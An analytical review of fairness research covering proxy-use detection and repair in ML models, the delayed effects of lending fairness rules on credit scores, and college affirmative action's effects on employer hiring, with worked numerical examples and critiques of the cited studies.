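It would be convenient if a model's verdict depended only on its inputs and outputs, since nobody could then change the verdict by rewriting the code. Datta and colleagues prove that this is impossible if a definition of proxy use is to have four natural properties:

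- "Explicit use": if race is an input and changing it alone can change the output, the model has proxy use of race.
- "Preprocessing": a model with proxy use still has it after somebody replaces one input with a calculation that always produces the same value from the other inputs.
- "Dummy": adding or removing an input that the model ignores makes no difference.
- "Independence": if a model's inputs are independent of race, it does not have proxy use of race.

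The proof in the privacy paper uses an example with three random bits, which can be restated in terms of the masked bank. Suppose the bank's file contains a code that is 1 for interested white applicants and uninterested black applicants, and 0 for everybody else. A model approves white applicants whose code is 1 and black applicants whose code is 0. Race is an input that affects the decision, so by explicit use the model has proxy use of race.

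Now we can add interest as an input that the model ignores. The model still has proxy use, by the dummy property. Race and interest together determine the code, so we can replace the code with a calculation from those two, and the model still has proxy use, by preprocessing. But this model uses race once to produce the code and again to undo it, so it approves exactly the people who are interested. Since race no longer affects the decision, the dummy property allows us to remove it. The only remaining input is interest, which is independent of race, so the model has no proxy use, by independence. The four properties therefore contradict each other.

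Datta and colleagues respond by applying the properties to the program's text. Preprocessing then means pasting the calculation into the program without simplifying it, so both uses of race stay visible. They show that their definition satisfies all four properties in this form.

The drawback is that two programs that make the same decisions can be judged differently. "Approve if interest is high" has no proxy use. The program that works out the code and then undoes it has proxy use, because replacing either use of race on its own would change the decisions. Yet every applicant gets the same answer from both programs, so it is hard to see whom the second one harms.

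Because the method depends on how the program is written, it can also miss a real proxy. The masked bank could rewrite its program to check first whether an applicant is interested. The program would then check whether the postcode is white for interested applicants and whether it is black for uninterested ones. Each postcode check still has an association of 1 with race, but it affects only half the applicants, so its influence falls to 0.25. With thresholds of 0.9 for association and 0.3 for influence, an auditor would flag the original program and clear the rewritten one, even though both approve the same people. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that someone can deliberately evade their method, and they assume that the company cooperates with the audit.

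### Finding proxies

The detection algorithm goes through every expression in the program. If an expression occurs several times, the algorithm tries replacing every combination of its occurrences. It calculates the association and influence of each decomposition and reports those that reach both thresholds.

The algorithm works on programs written in a small language of arithmetic, logic and if-then-else statements. This language can express decision trees, which put a case through a series of questions, random forests, which combine many such trees, and linear models, which add up weighted features. Because the order of addition doesn't matter, the algorithm can examine any group of terms in a linear model, even terms that are far apart in the program's text. The search therefore takes a lot of computation, since a model with 30 terms has over a billion possible groups. Deep neural networks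 written in this language would be prohibitively large.

Measuring influence exactly requires comparing every pair of people in the data. With 48,000 people there are about 2.3 billion pairs, so the algorithm uses a random sample of them. By a standard bound, about 18,000 pairs are enough to be 95% sure that an estimate is within 0.01 of the exact figure.

Datta and colleagues prove that the algorithm is sound and complete, meaning that it reports every decomposition of the program that meets the thresholds and no others. They add that completeness is relative to a definition that does not capture all indirect discrimination. For example, many steps may each have too little influence to cross the threshold but a large influence together, as the pieces of the rewritten masked program do.

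The guarantees also depend on the data. The auditor needs to know or infer each person's protected attribute. Datta and colleagues defend this by arguing that an audit uses the information for a better purpose than the model might. If the dataset lacks an association that exists in the world, the algorithm misses the proxy and doesn't send it to the oracle for judgment.

The opposite danger is that the algorithm finds an association that exists only by chance, which becomes more likely as it tests more expressions. The privacy paper proposes two safeguards. One is to accept only proxies that reappear in data held back from the search. The other is to shuffle the data, measure how strong an association arises by chance, and correct for the number of tests. The shuffling test can show that an association is not zero but not that it exceeds ε, and Datta and colleagues leave a test for that to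 future work.

### Removing them

When the oracle rejects a proxy use, a repair algorithm simplifies the program near it by replacing an expression with a constant. The algorithm considers the suspect step, the expressions inside it and, if the step is the condition of an if-then-else statement, the branches that follow. For each of these, it finds the constant that reduces accuracy least. It then makes the most accurate replacement that brings either association or influence down to the threshold, and searches the new program for further violations.

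This process always ends, because each repair makes the program smaller and replacing the suspect step with a constant is always a valid repair. At the chosen thresholds, the final program has no proxy use that the oracle would reject. The process doesn't require retraining the model or knowing how the company trained it.

This guarantee does not cover the quality of the repaired rule. If the auditor sets low thresholds for the masked bank, the only possible repair is to replace the postcode question with a fixed answer. The answer "always white" produces a sensible rule that makes offers to everyone who is interested, while "always black" produces an absurd rule that makes offers only to people who are not interested. The algorithm chooses the more accurate rule, but if it measures accuracy against the bank's past decisions, the two are equally accurate because each matches half of those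 decisions.

To measure how much repair usually changes a model's predictions, Datta and colleagues inserted a decision tree that predicted alcohol use at random positions inside another that predicted students' grades. The detection algorithm found the inserted tree every time, as the completeness proof implies it should. After repair, the share of students who got the same prediction as before fell in proportion to the inserted tree's influence, so removing a minor proxy changed few predictions. Occasionally a repair changed none, because the training software had left unnecessary questions in the tree.

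### Three datasets

The Adult dataset contains about 48,000 records from the US census and is a common benchmark in fairness research. Using it, Datta and colleagues treated an income above $50,000 as the condition for a loan and gender as the protected attribute. They deleted gender and trained a decision tree on the remaining features. The tree's first split was on "relationship", a strong proxy for gender because its possible values include "husband" and "wife", which reveal gender in most cases.

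They say the best solution would be to remove the gendered values from the relationship feature, but they used the repair algorithm to show how it works. The algorithm left the relationship question in place and replaced a question about education, further down one of the branches, with a constant. This made the relationship question much less influential and reduced the association between the whole tree's decisions and gender. Most of the tree stayed the same. The repaired model met the thresholds, but it still used a feature that encodes gender to make some of its decisions.

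Deleting the relationship feature may not be enough either. In the privacy paper, Datta and colleagues used the same data with marital status as the protected attribute, and again found that relationship was a strong proxy. They deleted it and retrained the model. The new tree's predictions had little association with marital status overall, but the tree contained a new proxy that combined three of the remaining features (age, sex and capital losses). Its association and influence were both 0.1.

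Both results concern a large dataset and an easily recognised proxy. The other two examples in the discrimination paper are weaker evidence.

One example from Datta and colleagues uses promotion exams that 118 firefighters took in New Haven, 77 for lieutenant and 41 for captain. The fire department promoted nobody because too few minority candidates qualified, and a group of candidates sued and won in the Supreme Court case *Ricci v. DeStefano*. Datta and colleagues represent the promotion rule as a tree that checks which job a candidate applied for and applies that job's cut-off score. They count black and Hispanic candidates together as the minority. The whole tree has an association of 0.044 with race, while the parts for the two jobs have associations of 0.051 and 0.060. They say that eligibility rates do not differ appreciably between the groups, and that nobody could identify the underlying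 problem without looking inside the model.

The exam results contradict this. According to TheCourt.ca's *Ricci v. DeStefano*, all 10 candidates eligible for promotion to lieutenant were white, and of the 9 eligible for captain, 7 were white and 2 were Hispanic. So 17 of 68 white candidates (25%) were eligible, compared with 2 of 50 minority candidates (4%). The minority rate is 16% of the white rate, so an ordinary four-fifths test detects the disparity from outside.

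These figures also show a mistake in the discrimination paper's explanation of its result. The paper says that no "non-minorities" met the criteria for lieutenant and only three did for captain. It should say "minorities", since the same passage then says that a passing lieutenant grade perfectly predicts non-minority status, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) records that white candidates did better than minority candidates. The number for captain should apparently be two.

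The differences between 0.044, 0.051 and 0.060 are too small to mean much in a group of this size. The association for the whole procedure, calculated from the numbers of eligible candidates, is about 0.043. Replacing one of the two eligible Hispanic candidates with a white candidate would have raised it to about 0.063, a larger change than any of the differences the argument relies on.

Another problem is that the definition measures each part's association by applying its cut-off to all 118 candidates, including those who took the other exam. Among the people who took each exam, the association is about 0.084 for lieutenant and 0.015 for captain, so the captain decision was less closely associated with race than the procedure as a whole. If race had nothing to do with the results, white candidates would fill all ten lieutenant places about 0.2% of the time, while minority candidates would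 fill two or fewer of the nine captain places about 22% of the time. The evidence of a racial gap is therefore strong for lieutenant and weak for captain.

The last dataset, Japanese Credit, covers 125 people who applied for consumer credit and includes lending rules written by an expert. One rule rejects unemployed, unmarried women, and a comment in the original file calls it discriminatory but realistic for Japan at the time. Datta and colleagues removed gender from the data, trained a decision tree and checked whether it used a substitute for gender. The tree as a whole had an association of only 0.005 with gender, while its first split, on unemployment, had an association of 0.020.

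Datta and colleagues give no margin of error for either figure. In a sample of 125, two unrelated yes-or-no features that each split people evenly would have an association of at least 0.005 about one time in five, so the figure for the whole tree is consistent with no association. An association of 0.020 would arise by chance only about once in a hundred times, but the algorithm tests every expression in a tree, which makes a chance result of this size more likely. Even if the link between joblessness and gender is real, they think a lender could defend the question as a business necessity, because having a job is relevant to whether someone can repay.

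## Delayed outcomes: whether a fairness rule leaves a group better off

Datta and colleagues judge a model by the steps it takes to reach a decision. A lender could pass their audit and still make loans that lower its borrowers' credit scores. Liu and colleagues compare a bank that only maximises profit with one that must also satisfy statistical parity or equal true positive rates, and ask which leaves the disadvantaged group with a higher average credit score.

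### One round of lending

The model has two groups, A and B, of which A is disadvantaged. Everyone has a score x, and π(x) is the share of a group with that score. A person with score x repays with probability ρ(x), whichever group they belong to. If the bank earns u₊ on a repaid loan and u₋ (a negative number) on a default, its expected gain from lending to that person is

u(x) = u₊ × ρ(x) + u₋ × (1 − ρ(x))

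The borrower's score changes by c₊ after repayment and by c₋, also negative, after a default, so the expected change is

Δ(x) = c₊ × ρ(x) + c₋ × (1 − ρ(x))

The bank lends to people with score x with probability τ(x). The average change in a group's score is then

Δμ = Σ π(x) × τ(x) × Δ(x)

The bank's profit per member of the group is the same sum with u(x) in place of Δ(x). People the bank refuses add nothing to Δμ because, in the model, a refusal leaves their scores unchanged.

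A bank under a fairness constraint looks for the most profitable way to comply.

Suppose that a repaid loan adds 75 points to a borrower's score and a default removes 150. If the borrower repays with probability ρ, a loan changes the expected score by 225ρ − 150, which is positive if ρ is above 2/3. Suppose also that the bank earns 1 on each repaid loan and loses 4 on each default. Its expected gain is 5ρ − 4, so it expects to profit only if ρ is above 0.8. Each group is divided as follows.

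| Chance of repaying | Share of A | Share of B | Expected change in score | Bank's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20% | 80% | +52.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.7 | 30% | 0% | +7.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 20% | −60 | −2 |

The bank and the borrower disagree only about the middle row, where a loan would help the borrower but lose the bank money.

### The outcome curve

Liu and colleagues prove that, at any selection rate, lending to the highest scorers first is best for both the bank and the group if u(x) and Δ(x) rise with the score. Under this policy, a group's average change in score depends only on the share of its members who get loans. The outcome curve plots that average change against the selection rate.

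For group A, the curve starts at zero, climbs steeply to +10.5 at a selection rate of 20%, when everyone in the top row has a loan, and then climbs more gently to its peak of +12.75 at 50%. After that, each loan goes to someone who will probably default, and the curve falls. It crosses zero at 71.25% and ends at −17.25 when the bank lends to everybody. The curve can never bend upwards, because each additional borrower is at most as likely to repay as the one before.

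A rule causes active harm if the group's average score falls, which happens to A at any selection rate above 71.25%. It causes relative harm if the group does worse than it would under a bank that only maximises profit. That bank lends to 20% of A, which raises A's average score by 10.5, so relative harm occurs at rates below 20% and above 53.75%. At 60%, for example, A's average rises by only 6.75, compared with 10.5 without the rule.

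The profit-maximising bank causes no active harm here, and Liu and colleagues show that it never does if every loan the bank wants to make also raises the borrower's expected score, because the group's average then cannot fall. In the linear version, this condition means that the ratio of the loss from default to the gain from repayment is higher for the bank than for the borrower (4 to 1 against 2 to 1 in the example). The justification for this assumption is that a bank loses the whole loan in a default but earns only the interest when the borrower repays.

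This is reasonable for ordinary bank lending but less so for a lender that charges very high interest or can seize valuable collateral. If a default cost the lender only half of what a repaid loan earned, it would profit from anyone with a repayment chance above 1/3, so it would lend to all of A and lower the group's average by 17.25 points even without a fairness rule. *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020), a later paper that Liu and colleagues wrote with two others, acknowledges that profit-maximising loans can harm borrowers.

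### The size of the group decides the result

The table gives the most profitable way for the bank to comply with each rule.

| Rule | A's share of the population | Selection rates (A, B) | Change in A's average | Change in B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | Any | 20%, 80% | +10.5 | +42 |
| Statistical parity | Under 20% | 80%, 80% | −5.25 | +42 |
| Statistical parity | 20% to 50% | 50%, 50% | +12.75 | +26.25 |
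| Statistical parity | Over 50% | 20%, 20% | +10.5 | +10.5 |
| Equal true positive rates | Under about 13% | 85.25%, 80% | −8.4 | +42 |
| Equal true positive rates | About 13% to 51% | 50%, 59% | +12.75 | +30.8 |
| Equal true positive rates | Over about 51% | 20%, 27% | +10.5 | +14.2 |

When A is small, the bank would rather make bad loans to A than give up good loans to B. Suppose 10 of 100 applicants belong to A, and the bank lends to half of each group. Raising both rates to 80% adds three loans in A, which lose 2 each, and 27 in B, which earn 0.5 each. The bank loses 6 and gains 13.5, so it raises the rates. If 20 of the 100 applicants belong to A, the loss and the gain are both 12. If A is any larger, the bank prefers to stay at 50%, which is also the best possible rate for A.

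Requiring equal true positive rates can fail in the same way. In group B, 80% would repay, and a bank that lends to the top row reaches 90% of them. In group A, only 59% would repay, and 20 of every 59 repayers are in the bottom row, where the chance of repaying is 0.4. To reach 90% of A's repayers, the bank must lend to everyone in the first two rows and to people in the bottom row who make up 35.25% of A. That lowers A's average even more than parity does.

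Liu and colleagues prove that both criteria can lead to improvement, stagnation or decline. Statistical parity causes decline if A is small enough and if lending to A at the rate a profit-maximising bank uses for B would lower A's average score. Under some conditions, each criterion improves on profit maximisation for some intermediate range of group sizes.

Neither rule is always better for A. In the example, if A makes up between 13% and 20% of the population, parity causes active harm while equal true positive rates give A the best possible result. Below 13%, both rules cause active harm, but parity causes less. Liu and colleagues identify one family of cases where equal true positive rates are safer. In these cases, A's scores have the same distribution as B's but shifted down, the chance of repayment rises linearly with the score, and lending to everyone in A who scores above the group's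 average still raises that average. Equal true positive rates then help A whenever parity does, and for some group sizes they help A when parity harms it.

Parity never selects fewer people from A than a profit-maximising bank would, as long as that bank selects a smaller share of A than of B. Requiring equal true positive rates sometimes does. An example in the appendix uses scores from 1 to 6, with the chance of repayment proportional to the score and the bank breaking even at 4. Suppose that 80% of A score 5 and 20% score 1, while 90% of B score 5 and 10% score 3. The bank lends to everyone who scores 5. Because the people it refuses in A would rarely have repaid, it lends to 95% of the people in A who would repay, compared with 94% in B. The most profitable way to equalise these rates is to refuse a few applicants in A who score 5, which cuts A's selection rate from 80% to 78.75%, even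 though A already has lower average scores and a lower selection rate than B.

The general statement of this result has no condition on group size, but the example works only if A makes up no more than about two-thirds of the population. If A were larger, the bank would prefer to lend to some of B's weaker applicants. This condition is unnecessary when scores vary so finely that some people in A are exactly at the bank's break-even point.

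Liu and colleagues also consider a softer rule, which charges the bank a penalty for any gap between the groups instead of forbidding one. They find that its results lie between those of profit maximisation and the strict rule. An intermediate result can be the best one for the group. If A is 10% of the population, a moderate penalty for unequal selection rates makes the bank raise A's rate from 20% to 50%. The bank stops there because closing the gap further would lose it more on bad loans than it would save in penalties. A then gains 12.75 points, whereas it would have lost 5.25 under full parity.

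### Real credit scores, assumed consequences

Liu and colleagues tested whether such harm could arise with real score distributions by running a simulation on a sample of 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, which range from 300 to 850. They compared black and white non-Hispanic borrowers and used national demographic data to set the groups' shares at 18% and 82%. They counted as a defaulter anyone who fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the following 18 to 24 months. Repayment rates at a given score differed somewhat between the groups, so the simulation dropped the assumption that repayment depends on the score alone and used each group's own rates. A repaid loan again added 75 points and a default removed 150.

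When the bank lost 4 on a default for each 1 it earned, parity made it lend to so many black applicants that their average score fell. Equal true positive rates left them with about the same average change in score as profit maximisation. When the bank lost 10 for each 1, neither rule lowered their average score. Such a bank needs a repayment chance of about 91% before it will lend, so it makes far fewer loans, and matching the groups' rates does not increase lending to black applicants enough to lower their average score.

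The scores and repayment rates in this exercise are real, but the loss ratios and score changes are assumptions. It therefore shows that parity could lower a group's average score under plausible conditions, not that any actual policy has done so. The result also depends on each group's share of the population. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses the same credit data but sets black borrowers' share at 12%. In Liu and colleagues' model, a smaller share can only move the common selection rate under parity towards the rate that suits the majority, so the danger of overlending would be at least as great.

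### Underestimated scores and noisy scores

So far the bank has known everyone's true chance of repaying. Liu and colleagues next suppose that it systematically underestimates the chances of group A. It then lends to too few members of A, with or without a fairness rule, which leaves more room for a rule to help.

For example, suppose the bank underestimates group A by mistaking half of its best applicants for people with a 0.7 chance of repaying. To maximise profit, the bank now lends to only 10% of A, and A's average rises by 5.25 points instead of 10.5. A rule that raises the lending rate to 50% still increases the average by 12.75 points, so its benefit over profit maximisation grows from 2.25 points to 7.5. The range of lending rates that improve on profit maximisation also widens, from 20–53.75% to 10–62.5%. But a rate of 80% still lowers A's average by 5.25 points.

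Real credit scores may instead contain more random error for some groups than for others. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the credit reports of 50 million US consumers to property and demographic records. They found that a widely used score was 7% to 9% worse at predicting default for minority or low-income mortgage applicants, by a standard measure of predictive accuracy. In their model of mortgage lending, the random error in minority applicants' scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large as for other applicants. Fitting a separate model to each group barely improved the predictions, because much of the problem came from thin credit files, which contain too few loans or too few years of history.

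Noise in a group's scores does not support fairness constraints in the way that underestimation does. If A's scores were pure noise, the bank would know only that 59% of the group would repay. It would lend to nobody in A, and each loan that a rule forced it to make would lower the borrower's expected score by 17.25 points, so A's outcome curve would slope downwards from the start. The remedy for noise is better information. Blattner and Nelson estimate that making scores equally precise across groups would remove up to about half of the gap in approval rates, and that nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would go to people whom lenders now inefficiently refuse.

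### Aiming at the outcome directly

Parity and equal true positive rates may raise A's average score, but only as a side effect. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest that the bank maximize the rise in A's average score while giving up no more than a fixed amount of profit. The solution is again to lend to the highest scorers first. The bank stops at the peak of A's outcome curve or when it has given up the allowed profit, whichever comes first.

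In the example, each loan to someone with a 0.7 chance of repaying costs the bank 0.5. For every 100 people in A, a budget of 5 pays for ten such loans and raises the group's gain from 10.5 to 11.25. A budget of 15 pays for all thirty and raises the gain to its maximum. A larger budget would not help the group more, because further loans would lower its gain.

The outcome-based rule can cost the bank much less than parity. If A is 30% of the population and both rules lend to half of A, parity costs the bank 15 for every 100 applicants, while the outcome-based rule costs 4.5. Parity costs more because it also cuts lending to B from 80% to 50%, which the outcome-based rule leaves unchanged. However, the outcome-based rule generally requires different thresholds for the two groups, which Liu and colleagues note may face legal challenges.

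Rolf and colleagues develop this into a general method for trading off profit against welfare. Each person has a predicted profit p and a predicted welfare gain w, and the decision-maker selects a person if (1 − α)p + αw is at least zero, where α is the weight on welfare. In the example's units for profit and score changes, the bank lends to the people with a 0.7 chance whenever α is above 1/16, but it does not lend to those with a 0.4 chance at any value of α.

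They also prove that requiring parity between two groups is equivalent to some choice of welfare scores that are positive or zero for everyone in the disadvantaged group, A, and negative or zero for everyone in the advantaged group, B. This makes parity look odd as a measure of welfare, because a loan to someone in A counts as a benefit even if that person will probably default, while a loan to someone in B never counts as one. Someone who values parity for other reasons, such as equal access to credit, need not accept this as a criticism.

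The outcome-based rule depends on good predictions of welfare. Rolf and colleagues prove that errors in the two predictions reduce the combined objective by at most the weighted sum of their average sizes, so small errors do little harm. They also tested the rule on choosing which abalone to harvest, using a welfare score that favoured taking older animals. When they trained the predictions on only 16 examples, the welfare predictions were so poor that putting any weight on them reduced welfare.

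### Refusals, averages and unknown consequences

The assumption that being refused does not lower an applicant's score makes the profit-maximising bank look better, because that bank refuses the most people in group A. Liu and colleagues defend the assumption for credit scores because a refused application lowers a score only slightly compared with a default. They also show how to include a drop in score after a refusal, and their results hold as long as the profit-maximising bank still does not lower the group's average score.

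That condition fails if a refusal lowers a score enough. If every refusal took 50 points off a score, the profit-maximising bank would lower A's average by 29.5 points, because it refuses 80% of the group. Parity at an approval rate of 80% would lower the average by only 15.25. Parity at this rate is better for A than profit maximisation if a refusal lowers a score by more than 26.25 points, about a sixth of the drop from a default. A refused inquiry alone is unlikely to lower a score that much. But someone without loans builds no record of repayment, and Blattner and Nelson describe how unequal access to credit becomes unequal credit information later.

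Valdrighi and colleagues do set a penalty for refusal, of 50 points, and ask whether a bank might itself gain from being fairer. They treat lending as a case of performative prediction, the study of predictions whose use changes the population they describe. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of that field, recasts Liu and colleagues' model in the same way. A loan to a borrower at the bank's break-even point neither makes nor loses money on average. If that borrower repays, the next loan is likely to be profitable, and if the borrower defaults, the bank can refuse next time. Lending slightly below the break-even point can therefore improve the bank's later results.

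In simulations with the 2003 credit data, the simulated bank lost five times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, and it gave some weight, on a scale from 0 to 1, to lowering the refusal rate of the worse-off group. When repaying a loan raised a borrower's credit score by 75 points, any weight below about 0.19 could be replaced by a higher one that left neither the bank nor the worse-off group worse off in the following round, and at least one of them better off. At a weight of about 0.19, the score threshold for black applicants fell from about 655 to about 580. The benefit disappeared when the bank instead aimed to close the gap in refusal rates, because it then also refused more white applicants, who were the majority and would have become better customers.

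These comparisons include the bank's results only after scores have changed, so they omit its losses on the extra loans in the first round. They also define fairness as fewer refusals, not higher scores. A simulation by Valdrighi and colleagues shows that a bank's success can differ from its borrowers'. They assumed that defaults lower scores and nothing raises them, and judged the bank by the accuracy of its decisions. Lending to more black applicants made the bank more accurate, because many of them defaulted and it could then correctly refuse them.

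The average also does not show how gains and losses are distributed within a group. When the selection rate for 100 people in A rises from 20% to 50%, 21 of the 30 new borrowers repay and gain 75 points each, while nine default and lose 150 each. The group's average rises by 2.25 points, but the number of defaulters rises from two to eleven. Whether this leaves the group better off depends on how much a bad loan hurts someone compared with how much a good one helps, and a credit score is a crude measure of either. Liu and colleagues say their equations could model well-being instead of scores, and they leave variation within groups to future work.

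Liu and colleagues (2018) deliberately study a single round of lending. They argue that the designer of a lending system usually reviews it after some period, and that over longer periods changes in the wider economy may matter more than the lending rule. Later work follows borrowers through many rounds. In one such study, *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026), a simulated lender reduced inequality more when it aimed for equal wealth than when it aimed for equal true positive rates.

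The most demanding assumption is that somebody knows how a loan changes a borrower's score. In the example, parity at a rate of 80% produces 51 repayments and 29 defaults for every 100 people in A. Each repayment adds 75 points, so the group's average score falls only if each default subtracts more than about 132. If a default subtracts less than about 92, A does better under parity than under profit maximisation. The assumed figure of 150 is therefore not far from values that would reverse the conclusion.

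A bank could try to estimate these effects from its own records, although it would have to separate what a loan did to a borrower's score from what would have happened anyway. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) presents a learning algorithm that keeps the probability of returning a rule with unfair delayed effects below a limit the user sets. Under mild assumptions, it finds a fair rule if one exists and the training data are sufficient. For lending, the data would have to include what happened to borrowers after earlier decisions, and a bank that has never lent to people with a 0.4 chance of repaying has no such records for them.

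## Affirmative action in admissions and what employers do next

A college place can change a student's prospects even if the student learns nothing there, because employers treat admission as evidence of ability. The strength of that evidence depends on whom the college admits, so employers have reason to interpret its degrees differently when its admissions policy changes. Kannan and colleagues study the consequences in a model with one college, two groups of students, and employers who draw the best conclusions they can from what they see.

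"Downstream Effects of Affirmative Action" notes that colleges practising affirmative action often state no goal beyond a diverse first-year class, and it proposes two longer-term goals. The first is that equally able students should have the same chance of being admitted and then hired, whatever their group. The second is that employers should have no reason to consider a graduate's group.

### The model

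Each student has a type t, an unobserved number that measures their value to an employer. Types in each group follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and the two groups differ in mean, variance or both. A student's exam score is their type plus a random error with mean 0 and variance 1. The college admits everyone whose score reaches a cutoff β, which may differ between the groups.

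Admitted students later receive a grade g, which is their type plus a new random error with variance γ². The college chooses γ², for example by marking more or fewer assignments, since averaging more marks reduces the error. It must grade both groups the same way. Withholding grades is equivalent to making γ² infinite.

An employer gains t − C by hiring a graduate of type t, where C is the cost of hiring. The employer knows how types are distributed in each group, which cutoffs the college uses and how noisy its grades are. It hires a graduate if the expected type, given the graduate's group, grade and admission, is at least C.

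Pipeline equal opportunity holds if students of the same type have the same chance of being both admitted and hired, whichever group they belong to. Hardt and colleagues' equal opportunity criterion concerns a single decision and averages over everyone who would succeed. *Fair Pipelines* (2017) had already extended that criterion to the final decision in a two-stage hiring process and showed that, under its assumptions, departures from fairness at the two stages multiply together. In the model of Kannan and colleagues, employers also react to the admissions stage.

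Irrelevance of group membership holds if the employer makes the same decision about both groups at every grade. The strong form also requires the employer to have the same beliefs about both groups at every grade, including how likely each type is. Any later decision-maker would then treat the groups alike too. Kannan and colleagues note that where competition pushes wages up to each worker's expected type, the strong form gives admitted students of the same type the same expected wage.

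### A common cutoff does not make hiring group-blind

Suppose that types average 0 in one group and 1 in the other, with a variance of 1 in both. Call them group 0 and group 1. The college admits everyone who scores at least 1, so two students of the same type have the same chance of getting in. If it reports no grades, the expected type of an admitted student is

E = μ + [σ² / √(1 + σ²)] × H((β − μ) / √(1 + σ²))

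where H(x) is the average of a standard normal variable among its values above x. For group 0, H(0.71) is about 1.30 and the average is 0.92. For group 1, H(0) is about 0.80 and the average is 1.56. An employer with a hiring cost of 1.2 would hire every graduate from group 1 and nobody from group 0.

This happens because the exam is noisy. A score of 2 is more likely to be partly due to luck if it comes from a group that averages 0, so the student's expected type is 1 in group 0 and 1.5 in group 1. Economists call this statistical discrimination. The employer holds two students with the same record to different standards, even though it bears no ill will towards group 0.

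Reporting grades softens the problem without removing it. If grades are as noisy as the exam, the employer's estimate becomes

E = (μ + g)/2 + (1/√6) × H((2β − μ − g)/√6)

With a common cutoff, μ and g affect this estimate only through their sum, so a graduate from group 0 needs a grade exactly one point higher to get the same estimate as a graduate from group 1. An employer with a cost of 1.2 requires a grade of 1.68 from group 0 and 0.68 from group 1. A student of type 1.5, whom the employer would hire if it could see types, has a 69% chance of admission in either group, but the chance of being both admitted and hired is 30% in group 0 and 55% in group 1.

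For groups with equal variances, the extra grade the employer demands is γ²/σ² times the difference in means, so noisier grades make the employer rely more on the group average. If the college halves the number of marks behind each grade, γ² doubles and the chances for a student of type 1.5 become 23% and 58%. In *Degrees of Devaluation*, Mishra (2026) finds a pattern in Indian wage data that is consistent with this mechanism, but does not claim to have isolated the cause.

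A group with a higher variance does not always need a higher grade, although Kannan and colleagues say in their introduction that it does. If group 0's variance were 4 instead of 1, the grade it needed would fall from 1.68 to 0.76, because a more varied group contains more students well above the employer's cost.

### Perfect exams and missing grades

If exams measured type without error, the college could meet both goals by setting one cutoff for everybody, at or above the highest hiring cost of any employer. Every graduate would then be worth hiring, whatever their grades. The groups would still not be equally represented. With a cutoff of 1.2, the college would admit about 12% of group 0 and 42% of group 1.

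Real exams contain error, but a college can get a similar result by withholding grades and raising the common cutoff until the average admitted student in each group is worth hiring. Employers cannot tell graduates in the same group apart, so they hire them all. A student's chance of getting a job then equals the chance of admission, which depends only on type. Such a cutoff always exists in the model because the average type of admitted students rises without limit as the cutoff rises.

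For an employer with a cost of 1.2, the common cutoff must be at least 1.713. At 1.72, admitted students average 1.20 in group 0 and 1.81 in group 1, and the employer hires all of them. The college admits 11% of group 0 and 31% of group 1. If some employers have a cost of 2, the cutoff must rise to about 3.54, and the college admits only 0.6% of group 0 and 3.6% of group 1. The policy is therefore practical only for very selective colleges.

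A college that cared only about group-blind hiring could admit many more people from group 1. With no grades and a hiring cost of 1.2, it could set a cutoff of −0.43 for that group and admit 84% of it. But students of the same type would then have very different chances of admission depending on their group, so pipeline equal opportunity would fail.

Kannan and colleagues cite elite business schools as a real example of grade withholding. Gottlieb and Smetters (2011), in *Grade Non-Disclosure*, found the practice at most of the 15 most selective US MBA programmes and at none ranked 20th to 50th. This fits the prediction that only selective schools can manage without grades, but Gottlieb and Smetters argue that students, who vote for non-disclosure at many of these schools, favour it because it lets them study less and still earn a wage based on the average ability of their class. This suits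 the majority when a few exceptional students pull the average above the median. These schools usually still reveal their best students through awards, so employers can learn something from the absence of an award.

Withholding grades also has drawbacks that the model leaves out, because it assumes students cannot choose how hard to work. *Making the Grade (But Not Disclosing It)* (2022) estimates that non-disclosure reduced MBA students' effort in a given course by about 4.9%. Students took harder courses and did more outside class, but they left their first employers sooner.

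Hiding only some grades could make matters worse. In the model, a transcript with fewer grades is a noisier signal, and as long as employers still see some grades, more noise increases how much higher a grade they demand from the group with the lower mean. Lohman (2026), in *Debate rages over U-M's plan to hide letter grades*, reports that the University of Michigan plans to keep letter grades off the transcripts of some first-year students. The debate there is about whether this helps students adjust to college or shields them from reality, and has little to do with employers' use of group membership.

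### One employer with a known cost

If the college reports grades but expects all its graduates to apply to one employer, whose cost it knows, it can always make that employer group-blind by using a different cutoff for each group. At any grade, a higher cutoff raises the employer's estimate of the student, with no upper limit. The college picks a grade too low to get anyone hired without the evidence of the exam, then sets each group's cutoff so that a student with that grade is just worth hiring. For a cost of 1.2 and a grade of 1, the cutoffs are 2.01 for group 0 and 0.34 for group 1.

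Kannan and colleagues prove that the employer's estimate at a given grade rises with both the group's mean and its cutoff. If two groups have the same variance and the same cutoff, the employer's estimate is higher for the group with the higher mean. To equalize the estimates, the college has to set a higher cutoff for the group with the lower mean. Affirmative action usually lowers the cutoff for that group, which in this model gives employers more reason to take group membership into account.

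The table compares five policies when the employer's cost is 1.2. Where the college reports grades, they are as noisy as the exam. In each pair of figures, the first is for group 0.

| Policy | Exam cutoffs | Share admitted | Grade needed for the job | Chance of place and job, type 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cutoff, grades reported | 1, 1 | 24%, 50% | 1.68, 0.68 | 30%, 55% |
| Common cutoff, no grades | 1.72, 1.72 | 11%, 31% | None | 41%, 41% |
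| Group-blind employer | 2.01, 0.34 | 8%, 68% | 1, 1 | 21%, 61% |
| Equal admission rates | 1, 2 | 24%, 24% | 1.68, 0.01 | 30%, 29% |
| Pipeline equal opportunity | −0.11, 2.16 | 53%, 21% | 2.16, −0.11 | 24%, 24% |

Making the employer group-blind widens the gap in students' overall chances. The employer demands the same grade from all graduates, but a student of type 1.5 from group 0 is much less likely to become a graduate. Kannan and colleagues prove that with informative grades, equal variances and different means, no pair of admission cutoffs can both make the employer group-blind and give students of the same type equal overall chances. If the employer demands the same grade from everyone, equal overall chances require equal chances of admission, and therefore equal cutoffs. But with equal cutoffs, the employer demands a higher grade from the group with the lower mean.

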